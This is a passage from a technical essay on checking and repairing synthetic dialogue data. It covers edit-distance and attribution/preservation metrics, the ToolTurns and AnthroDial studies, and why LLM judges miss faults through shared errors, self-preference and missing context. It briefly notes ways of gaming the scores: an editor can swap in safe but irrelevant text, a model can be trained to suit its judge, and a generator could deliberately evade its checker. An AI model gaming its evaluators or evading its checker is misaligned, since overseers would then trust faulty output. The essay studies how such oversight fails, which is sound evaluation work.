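These thresholds can reject a dialogue with a higher overall score than one they accept. The overall score, out of 100, gives the message score and the dialogue score equal weight. Suppose every message in one dialogue fails one of the five checkboxes for natural style, which make up a quarter of the message score, but the dialogue has no other faults. Each message scores 0.95, the overall score is 97.5 and the program accepts the dialogue. In another dialogue, every message is perfect, but the dialogue fails one of the four checkboxes for its overall development. The dialogue score falls to about 0.98 and the overall score is 99.0, but the program rejects the dialogue.

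These decisions would look like mistakes if the record held only the overall score. AnthroDial attaches a field called `filter_result` to each dialogue, which records the dialogue's status, any violations from the first check, the overall score, a grade, the score for each quality and the failed checkboxes. For rejected dialogues, it also writes a failure record with the failed qualities, the text at fault, the recent messages, the judge's reason and a suggested repair.

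The failure records also help improve the generator. A program sorts recent failures by the instruction file most relevant to each, and a model rewrites the file with the most failures. For example, if four recent failures concern style or timing and three concern the characters' personalities, the model rewrites the messaging-style instructions. The program archives the old file before each rewrite. Because the instructions change between rounds, dialogues from the same model may come from quite different prompts. The saved prompts can be used to tell these dialogues apart.

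Some rejected dialogues return to the dataset after being repaired and checked again. These and the accepted dialogues supplied 16,436 training examples, each containing one message decision. Song and colleagues don't report how many examples came from repaired dialogues. Labeling each example by whether its dialogue was repaired would let a builder compare the two groups.

Rejected dialogues also affect averages. The framework's strictest measure is the share of valid dialogues that pass every checkbox, and one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without extended reasoning, scored 6.59%. That matches 6 passes out of 91. Every model had 100 test cases, so the other nine dialogues probably had fatal faults. Excluding them changes the score little here, but a generator that often fails the first check could look excellent if the builder averaged only the dialogues that passed it. Song and colleagues therefore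 recommend reporting validity and quality separately.

### Five measurements

With drafts, reports and final texts on file, a builder can calculate five basic measures:

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Flagged drafts ÷ drafts checked | Whether the flags were correct |
| Edit distance | The fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text | Whether the meaning changed |
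| Fault reduction | (Faults before − faults after) ÷ faults before | Faults the detector can't find |
| Preservation | The share of edits that keep the draft's purpose, or how similar the two texts are | Whether the edit was necessary |
| Human preference | Pairs in which people chose the edited version ÷ all pairs | Why they chose it |

Edit distance is the easiest to automate. To find it for words, a program compares the first *i* words of the draft with the first *j* words of the edited text and builds up the answer from shorter pieces:

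*d*(*i*, *j*) = min[*d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s*].

The three options are deleting a word, inserting one, and pairing a word in the draft with one in the edited text. For a pair, *s* is 0 if the words are the same and 1 if they differ.

Suppose a simulated patient's draft is "I can take aspirin but not penicillin." Here are two possible edits:

| Edited text | Edit distance | Distance ÷ words in draft | Meaning |
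|---|---|---|---|
| "I can take penicillin but not aspirin." | 2 | 0.29 | Reversed |
| "Penicillin is out, though aspirin is fine." | 7 | 1.00 | Unchanged |

In the first edit, five of the seven words match in order and the program substitutes the other two, so the distance is 2. The edited line could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that the patient can't take. The second edit is safe, but its distance is as large as if the fixer had replaced every word. Counting shared words regardless of order would be even more misleading, because the dangerous edit uses exactly the same words as the draft.

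*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a tool that makes deliberate changes to text, such as typos, new formatting and paraphrases, to test whether they affect a language model's answers. Tran compared edit distance with Llama 3.3 70B's judgements of whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. The rank correlation was −0.37, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that larger changes always go with lower ratings. Tran calls the two measures nearly independent, which is a little strong, but the correlation is far too weak for one to replace the other.

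The judge can also be wrong. Llama rated one pair as having the same meaning, although the original begins with "What is the capital of France" and the new version with "Why did the capital of France", which look like different questions. When an edit changes a name, a number or a "not", a person or a separate rule should check it, however small the distance is.

### Scoring the repair and the damage together

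If edits are scored only on the faults they remove, an editor can get a perfect score by replacing the draft with something safe and irrelevant. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *RARR* by scoring each edit on both the repair and how much of the draft it preserved.

RARR corrects factual claims in text from any language model. A model writes questions about a passage, searches the web for answers and checks whether each source disagrees with the passage. If one does, the model edits the passage to agree with that source.

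The first score, attribution, is the share of sentences in the edited passage that the sources fully support, according to human annotators. The second score, preservation, has two parts. Annotators give 1 if the edit completely keeps the original intent and 0 if it doesn't. A program then calculates

1 − (edit distance in characters ÷ length of the original),

with 0 as the minimum. Multiplying the two parts gives the preservation score, so an edit that changes the intent gets 0 however little text it alters.

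The harmonic mean combines attribution *A* and preservation *P*:

2*AP* / (*A* + *P*).

If the sources support three of four sentences after an edit, the intent is intact and the edit distance is 20% of the original length, then *A* is 0.75, *P* is 0.80 and the combined score is about 0.77. If the editor instead replaced the text with an encyclopedia article, *A* would be 1 and *P* would be 0, so the combined score would be 0.

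Gao and colleagues compared three editors on answers that the chatbot LaMDA gave at the end of multi-turn conversations:

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Character similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| LaMDA's own revision step | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% | 24.8% | 16.6% |
| RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 41.5% |

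EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia, scored clearly highest on attribution, but it often shortened a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several, and it changed the intent of most answers. RARR left more claims unsupported but preserved the original text much better. These systems date from 2021 and 2022, so the figures don't show how well a current editor would do, but improving attribution can still reduce preservation.

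Even a perfect editor would score below 100% for preservation, because a repair has to change something. When the researchers corrected 30 factual passages by hand until the sources supported everything, preservation averaged 88%. A builder can hand-edit a similar sample to set a realistic preservation target for the editing model.

Running the editor on drafts that need no repair also helps measure unnecessary edits. Among factual passages that the sources already supported almost completely, RARR left 90% unchanged and edited the other 10%, which had little or nothing wrong with them.

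RARR rejects any edit with an edit distance of more than 50 characters or half the length of the original. This stops the fixer from rewriting the whole passage, but some of the system's worst published edits are tiny. One changed a television programme's network from NBC to MeTV, which showed repeats of it much later. Another changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he can therefore count to five on one hand.

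The attribution and preservation scores both need some adjustment for dialogue. "I agree" needs no source, but it would lower the attribution score. A simulated user's preferences shouldn't count as unsupported claims either, because people are the authority on their own reactions, such as being frightened by a film. Gao and colleagues also suggest that preservation may deserve less weight in dialogue, where many different replies can be acceptable. For a simulated user, a builder could give the most weight to whether the edited turn still answers the assistant's question and makes the same request.

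The paired scores are still in use. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) credits the RARR team with introducing preservation and lists the team's character-based score as one of two frequently used measures. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) presents the same pair of scores and their harmonic mean.

A before-and-after score still combines different failures. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), which describes a newer editor of this kind, gives two possible reasons why edits may not help: the checker may miss small errors, or the fixer may introduce wrong changes. Both lower the final score, so the builder needs the violation reports to tell whether to improve the checker or the fixer.

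### The ToolTurns study

Gholami and colleagues tested their checker and fixer by scoring whole dialogues and by comparing individual drafts with their edited versions. The two methods gave very different impressions of how much the editing helped.

For the first test, they generated 322 dialogues with each of three simulated users. GPT-4o-mini then scored the user's side of each dialogue for seven qualities, including realism, clarity and awareness of what the assistant had written:

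| Simulated user | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no editor | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 32B, no editor | 0.862 |
| Qwen3 32B with checker and fixer | 0.871 |

The editor raised the score by 0.009. The researchers don't treat this as evidence that the editor works, because the difference is small compared with the judge's precision.

The second test used all 1,272 user turns from the Qwen3 dialogues generated without an editor. The checker ran on each turn, and the fixer ran on each flagged turn, with the same preceding dialogue. Nothing else changed, and neither the assistant nor the simulated user continued the conversation from the new wording. The same Qwen3 model wrote, checked and fixed the drafts.

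The checker flagged 543 turns, and the fixer changed the wording of 536. The number of faults, counted with the benchmark's coded rules, fell from 335 to 197, a reduction of 41.2%. That is an average of 0.257 fewer faults per rewritten turn (95% confidence interval 0.207 to 0.308). The count fell in 167 turns, rose in 37 and stayed the same in 332.

The 37 turns that got worse are about 7% of the rewrites. They are easy to overlook in the total, but a builder who saved the drafts could restore the original wording.

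#### What people preferred

A fall in the fault count doesn't prove that the new turns are better, so the researchers also collected human judgements. They chose 120 of the 536 rewritten turns at random and showed annotators the preceding dialogue followed by both versions, in random order and without indicating which was the draft. They told annotators to give accuracy about the assistant's messages the highest priority and natural style the lowest, and to ignore length.

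The annotators preferred the edited version in 76 pairs, or 63.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.2% to 71.7%. They couldn't choose a tie. If the two versions in some pairs were equally good, the annotators probably chose between them almost at random, which would pull the result towards 50%. The paper doesn't report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed.

The saved violation reports made it possible to break down the result by fault:

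| Fault reported by the checker | Edited version preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what the assistant wrote | 26 of 34 | 76.5% |
| Repetition | 13 of 17 | 76.5% |
| Lack of progress | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |
| Templating only | 27 of 47 | 57.4% |
| Verbosity | 5 of 19 | 26.3% |

The first three faults can stall a conversation, and repairing them helped about three times out of four. The checker reported templating, or reusing a sentence frame, in 75.9% of the turns it flagged, and templating was the only fault in 39.8%. For those turns, however, the preference for the edited version was small enough to be due to chance.

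For verbosity, annotators preferred the draft in 14 of 19 pairs, probably because the fixer cut details they considered useful, as it did with "Friday" in the hotel guest example. They preferred the edited version in 71 of the other 101 pairs (70.3%). But 19 pairs is a small sample, and this pattern emerged from comparing several categories after the fact. Someone should test it on new turns before removing verbosity from the checker's list.

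Gholami and colleagues suggest that a checker that ignored surface phrasing could keep most of the benefit with less work. At the rate in this study, about 216 of the 543 flagged turns would no longer need a fixer. They didn't test such a checker, and the human comparison may undervalue repairs to phrasing, because an annotator who reads one exchange may not mind a sentence that appears in thousands of dialogues, even though the repetition leaves the dataset with too little variety.

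Annotators also tended to choose versions that began by acknowledging the assistant's last message. The edited versions did this 43.3% of the time and the drafts 20.0%. In 46 pairs, only one version had an acknowledgement, and annotators chose that version 41 times. In the remaining 74 pairs, they preferred the edited version 56.8% of the time, which could be due to chance.

A polite opening may have influenced the annotators more than the rest of the message did. The researchers argue that the acknowledgement is often the repair itself, since a natural way to fix a turn that ignores the assistant is to respond to what the assistant wrote. The checker had reported that fault in 50.0% of the 46 pairs and 14.9% of the others, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out some effect of style. Adding acknowledgements to drafts that had no faults and asking people to compare the two versions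 would help separate the explanations.

### Why compare pairs

The whole-dialogue test was unlikely to detect a real effect from the fixer, because the fixer rewrote only 42.1% of the turns. If each rewrite raised the quality of its turn by 0.05, the average over all turns would rise by about 0.02.

Differences between conversations can hide a change of that size. For two independent sets of *n* dialogues whose scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

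√(2*s*² / *n*).

If *s* were 0.2, the standard error for 322 dialogues would be about 0.016, larger than the gain of 0.009. The ToolTurns runs started from the same requests, which removes some of the variation, but the conversations then diverged.

In a paired comparison, both versions of a turn have the same topic, assistant and earlier messages. These affect both scores about equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of their effect. If the differences within 322 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.05 / √322, or about 0.003.

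Subtracting the edited version's fault count from the draft's also cancels any constant error in the detector. If the detector counts one fault too many in every message, a draft with two real faults gets a count of three and an edited version with one real fault gets a count of two, so the difference is still one. This works only if the error is the same for both versions, and an editor can make it differ by rewording a fault so that it is harder to detect.

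Pairing also has a limitation, because the comparison stops at the edited turn. It can't show whether the assistant gives a better reply to the new wording, or whether several small repairs together improve the conversation. A researcher could test both by continuing the dialogue several times from each version and comparing the results.

### When the detector shares the checker's rules

The fall from 335 faults to 197 is partly circular as evidence of improvement, because the rules that counted the faults cover some of the same problems as the checker's list, including repetition and templating. When the checker flags a reused sentence frame and the fixer breaks it up, the fault count falls. This shows that the fixer followed the report, but not that the message improved.

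Suppose a simulated traveller has already asked "Can you show me hotels in Rome?" and the next draft is "Can you show me flights in Rome?" The fixer changes this to "Now book the nine o'clock flight you mentioned", although the assistant never mentioned a flight. The rules would count one fault in the draft and none in the edited version, because they check for the reused frame and can't detect the invented flight.

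Gholami and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the rules against the human choices. In 73 of the 120 pairs, both versions had the same number of faults under the rules, but people still chose the edited version in 45 of them. In the other 47 pairs, people chose the version with fewer faults 32 times. The researchers conclude that the rules miss many differences but rarely rank the worse version higher. The second claim seems generous, since people chose the version with more faults in 15 of those 47 pairs.

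The human comparison is a better test, though it isn't fully independent either, because the annotators were told to look for templated phrasing, which is also on the checker's list. But the human comparison does cover invented facts and missed questions, which matter more to the conversation.

AnthroDial has a stronger form of the same problem. The same judge selects the training dialogues, helps to set the rewards during further training and scores the finished model. After training, the share of valid dialogues from Qwen3.6-27B that passed every checkbox rose from 16% to 39%. That gain may reflect better dialogue, training to suit this judge, or both. Song and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges can favour particular lengths, styles and model families, but they report no human ratings that would separate the two effects. Blind human comparisons on a sample of dialogues would help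 more than using a different judge for the final test, though either would be an improvement.

### Why LLM judges reward vague turns

The whole-dialogue scores in the ToolTurns study don't reflect a large difference between the simulated users. GPT-4o-mini and unedited Qwen3 scored almost the same, and their turns were about equally long, at 40.2 and 42.1 words. But Qwen3 averaged 1.98 concrete references per turn, such as names and identifiers, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini made no concrete references in 43.1% of its turns, compared with 19.3% for Qwen3.

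A vague user turn may score well for accuracy and clarity, even though it tests the assistant less, because it contains little that the judge can mark down. If a user asks "Is Saturday's game at the Crypto.com Arena?", the judge can check whether anyone mentioned a Saturday game, but "Could you tell me more about that?" has no date or place to get wrong. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style.

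The same judge rated model-written users as more realistic than human-written ones. Gholami and colleagues used it to score 622 human-written dialogues from API-Bank, an older benchmark, and simulated dialogues that started from the same requests. The human-written users averaged 0.576 for realism and the edited Qwen3 users averaged 0.766. The gap doesn't show that Qwen3 writes more realistically than people, because the API-Bank dialogues are often shorter, use a different assistant and contain terse lines that people wrote for a benchmark. But a builder who used this score to choose edits could end up removing the short, plain messages that people write.

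Assistants also tend to get higher quality scores for text with nothing obviously wrong in it. In a test of nine assistants, GPT-5.4-mini scored highest for dialogue quality (0.817) but completed only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower for quality (0.809) and completed 69.6%, the highest rate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between quality score and completion rate was only 0.23.

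One request was for details of the Samsung Galaxy S23. The phone database returned an alphabetical list of brands that stopped at Lenovo, so no assistant could look up Samsung properly. GPT-5.4-mini gave up, completed none of the three requests in the dialogue and scored 0.925 for quality. Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. The judge decided it had completed all three requests but scored it 0.600 for quality.

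A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the assistants. Its judgments matched people's more closely on whether a request had succeeded (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa) than on quality (0.53). A model could judge edits the same way, by answering specific questions such as "Does the new version still ask for Friday?" instead of giving a general score for realism or flow.

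A program can also count the names, dates and numbers in each draft and its edited version, and send both versions to a person if any disappear without a matching violation report. In the hotel record, the loss of "Friday" would have triggered this review.

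## Why a checker misses faults

A checker can miss a fault because it makes the same mistake as the generator, because it is too lenient with text like its own, or because it lacks the information that would reveal the fault. These causes need different remedies. For example, using another model as the checker may avoid repeating the generator's mistake, but that model still can't account for a patient's allergy unless the program supplies that fact. A generator could also evade its checker deliberately, which is a separate security problem.

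### Shared mistakes

Suppose a simulated police call handler tells a caller to wait 24 hours before reporting an adult missing. This rule is a common myth, and police in Britain and the United States take reports straight away. If the generator learned the myth from its training text, a checker trained on much of the same text may have learned it too. If it has, it will pass the line however thoroughly it checks.

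Shared mistakes also limit how much a second checker can add. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty drafts, and the program flags a draft if either one objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same draft 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each checker and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty drafts, one checker misses 100. An independent second checker would reduce that to 10, but this one reduces it only to 55.

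The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker flags 5% of sound drafts and the correlation is again 0.5, the two together flag about 7.4%.

#### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

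| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

The random baseline makes the overlap look larger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even two unrelated models would match more often than chance. But the overlap also varied between pairs of models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

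Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to a checker's work. The errors of two models from different companies, measured as differences from human ratings, typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by both models.

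In another test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake, so the test overrated models that were less accurate than the key's model, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. A checker weaker than its generator could raise false alarms in the same way.

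#### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To measure whether they also make the same mistakes, researchers subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. An established measure, error consistency, is

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

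If the two checkers with 10% miss rates were independent, they would both catch the fault in 81% of faulty drafts and both miss it in 1%, so *c*ₑ is 0.82. With correlated misses, they both catch it in 85.5% and both miss it in 5.5%, so *c*ₒ is 0.91. Then (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ) is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which equals the correlation, as it always does when the checkers have equal miss rates.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted this measure to questions with several possible answers. Their version, called CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so the observed agreement on one question is

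Σ *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*),

which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option *o* and adds up the results. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices differ, but their agreement is about 0.50. If the models instead give 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.51 and 0.49, they make the same top choice, but their agreement is still only 0.51. A measure based on top choices would score these cases as 0 and 1.

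The expected agreement is

*p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × *w*,

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer. The factor *w* is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1), the chance that two random wrong answers match. CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as *k*. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Like the baseline that Kim and colleagues use, it treats all wrong options as equally tempting.

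#### Judges favour similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since an accurate model resembles an accurate judge and also deserves a high score. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

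Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked as correct 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so Qwen2.5-72B probably passed many wrong answers.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of older models, and they don't explain why the mistakes have converged.

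#### Different designs, same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, would make different mistakes from LLM judges. The researchers compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five gave 5,003 verdicts on text that people had already rated, including dialogue turns, essays and medical chats.

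For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch selected its 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of graded ratings. They then checked whether the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answers, for a total of 252 verdicts per decision model.

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

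The baseline is stricter than the one in the leaderboard study. It measures how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating, so a general tendency to give low marks can't explain the gap.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from sets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. On individual dialogue turns, Jev and the LLM judges had an average agreement of 0.57 with one another and 0.39 with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A human rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.36. The models were therefore about as close to the human labels as people were, but they seem to have applied a more uniform standard than the human raters did.

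Shared training may be one reason a checker misses faults. The Decider's training data included labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to one of the LLM judges. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what it used to train Jev.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades, in which the decision model handles the cases it is confident about and an LLM judge handles the rest. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the confidence threshold. Using more expensive LLM judges or combining several verdicts didn't help much. But the cascades often cut the cost by more than half, much as Anthropic's two-stage filter saves computation.

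#### Remedies for shared mistakes

Using a checker from another model family is an easy first step, but the evidence suggests that it removes only part of the overlap between the two models' errors. Giving the checker a reliable text to compare with the draft is more promising. For example, if the program retrieves the police force's own guidance on missing people, the checker can find where the draft contradicts it without already knowing the rule.

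RARR, an editor that searches the web, left more of LaMDA's sentences supported, but that result is for the whole editor and doesn't show how much the search reduced the checker's misses. The search may also find nothing useful or return pages that repeat a myth as fact.

Fixed rules can help even when they miss many faults, because their misses are largely unrelated to a language model's. Suppose a rule that compares quoted train times with a timetable misses 40% of faulty drafts, and a model independently misses 10%. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%, while two models that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5%.

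### A preference for familiar text

A checker may also pass a faulty draft because the text resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. The paper reports that models could recognise their own output, and that those better at recognising it preferred it more strongly.

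The researchers then used prompts and fine-tuning to change how well the models recognised their own text. According to the summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), fine-tuning strengthened both the models' recognition of their own text and their preference for it. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference, though fine-tuning can change other behaviour as well. If so, a pipeline that uses one model in every role, as ToolTurns does, is especially exposed to this bias.

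#### Is the preferred text actually better?

A model might prefer its own text because that text is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against a much weaker model's may correctly choose its own every time. Early experiments could mistake this for bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar objection to comparing a judge's scores for different models without human scores for the same text.

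One solution, used in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), is to subtract a trusted, independent "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives its own answer an 8 and the gold score is 7, the excess is 1, even if every other model deserves a 5.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. Using a stronger model to both write and check dialogue could therefore produce fewer faulty drafts but let a larger share of them pass.

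The bias doesn't always favour the judge's own text. On one dataset in *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. A model that underrates its own text would flag faults that aren't there if it checked its own drafts.

#### Self-preference with a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a task much closer to fault checking. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers against specific yes-or-no criteria. For two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine the right verdict, for example by checking whether an answer contained a forbidden comma or whether code passed a test.

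The researchers calculated how often each judge passed a criterion that the answer had actually failed. The self-preference ratio is

miss rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average miss rate on unrelated models' answers.

If a judge misses 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Following instructions | Code tests | Medical chat |
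|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Many of the ratios for following instructions, including GPT-5's, could be due to chance. The medical results are less certain because the standard was set by a majority vote of five models rather than by a program or a doctor.

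GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all the code tests. Its ratio of 20 on code reflects a small number of misses, heavily concentrated in its own code. Some of these misses may not have come from a preference for familiar text. A model that misunderstands a programming task may write the wrong code and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had failures to judge. This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation. But they measured difficulty by averaging over all twelve judges, so the grouping can't rule out misunderstandings that only GPT-5 had.

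#### Remedies for self-preference

The obvious remedy is to use different models as generator and checker. Separate models may also matter when evaluating a system, since g-AMIE's automatic rater ran on the same model as g-AMIE and rated it more favourably than the human raters did. A checker closely related to the generator may not be different enough, because Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves.

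A panel can reduce the bias further. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five families, accuracy on the instruction-following test stayed the same or rose for each member, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and a smaller part came from using different families. This fits Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that panels didn't beat the best single judge. A panel helps a builder who doesn't know which judge is best, but it can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

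More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on the instruction-following test. Judges favoured their own text much more when choosing between two answers than when answering yes-or-no questions about one. A fixer that also chooses between its own rewrite and another model's draft may therefore accept too many rewrites.

On the medical benchmark, self-preference was also stronger for criteria that described something an answer should not do. Most violation lists are written that way. A builder could try replacing "Does the reply invent a fact?" with "Does the conversation support every fact in the reply?" This might reduce self-preference, but that is only a guess based on the medical results, so the builder should compare both versions on drafts with known faults.

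### Missing information

A checker can't find some faults by reading the draft alone. Suppose a simulated counsellor suggests that a client phone his mother that evening, but the client said in last week's session that she had died. A checker that receives only today's conversation can't detect the mistake, and running it ten times or using a better model won't help. The same applies when a fault depends on a source document the checker isn't given. Some traits that pass from one model to another also leave no visible trace in the text.

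*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a checker gains from information about the patient. It contains 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common medicines. Each prescription comes with a patient profile of 20 fields, including age, allergies, kidney function, current medicines and recent meals. The checker must decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and which of 17 kinds of risk apply.

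In one case, a doctor prescribes 5 mg of warfarin once a day for a man with an irregular heartbeat. The prescription looks ordinary, but the man also takes 325 mg of aspirin a day, and the combination can cause serious bleeding.

Claude wrote the cases from medical reference texts, and medical students checked about 10% of them. Roughly half of the safe cases include something that looks dangerous but isn't, so a checker can't do well by flagging every patient with a long list of illnesses. The test used 729 cases involving medicines that weren't in the training data.

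#### What the profile changed

Adding the patient profile to the prompt barely improved accuracy on its own. The untrained Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict in 82.3% of cases with the profile and 81.2% with a blank one. Khosravi and colleagues then trained 12 models to work through the profile and link each risk to the field that caused it. They also trained six of these models without any patient details.

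The models trained with patient profiles were 12.0 to 20.0 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained without them. They caught about the same share of unsafe prescriptions, but their false-alarm rates were 12.1 to 39.7 points lower. Without the profiles, the models had kept their recall high by also flagging many safe prescriptions.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models without profiles, because their training examples included explanations based on patient details they weren't given. Training them on explanations that used only the information they had might have narrowed the gap.

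Profiles mattered more for identifying allergy risks than pregnancy risks. On a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall, scores for allergy risks were 43 to 51 with profiles and 19 to 32 without them. Scores for pregnancy risks remained between 85 and 95 without profiles, because the diagnosis and prescription usually revealed the pregnancy.

Missing information can also cause misses. Khosravi and colleagues took models trained with profiles and changed only what they received in the test. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a model designed for safety checks:

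| Information in the test | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's profile | 96.3% | 16.9% |
| The same prompt with a blank profile | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| A general question with no mention of a patient | 75.1% | About 22% |

Missing patient information can cause false alarms or misses, depending on the question. When the patient profile was blank, the model became more cautious and flagged half of the safe prescriptions. When the question didn't mention a patient, the model missed about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

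#### Making the checker use the information

Pasting a patient record into the checker's prompt isn't enough, because untrained models barely used the profiles. In another experiment, Khosravi and colleagues trained models to write out the relevant facts about the drug, explain how they applied to the patient and give evidence for each risk before flagging it. Qwen3-4B's false-alarm rate fell from 24.6% to 17.1%, and its recall fell only from 98.4% to 97.1%. Extra training without this written check didn't help, and supplying the check in the prompt made almost no difference.

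The trained models did much worse on real medication records. Khosravi and colleagues converted records from several public sources into the same format and used fixed medical rules to label each prescription as safe or unsafe. On hospital records, the trained Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 95.0% of the prescriptions labelled safe. The rules may have missed some real dangers, but a checker that flags almost everything isn't useful to a doctor. One reason is that the invented profiles were simpler than real ones, so the model may have learned to treat a detailed history as a sign of danger.

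This weakens the case for these particular checkers, but not for giving a checker the facts it needs. For some faults, a fixed rule can use those facts more reliably than a model. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a program can flag every draft that recommends a medicine on a list of penicillins. It will miss any brand name that isn't on the list, but adding a name is easier than correcting a model that tends not to use the allergy field.

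### Finding the remaining misses

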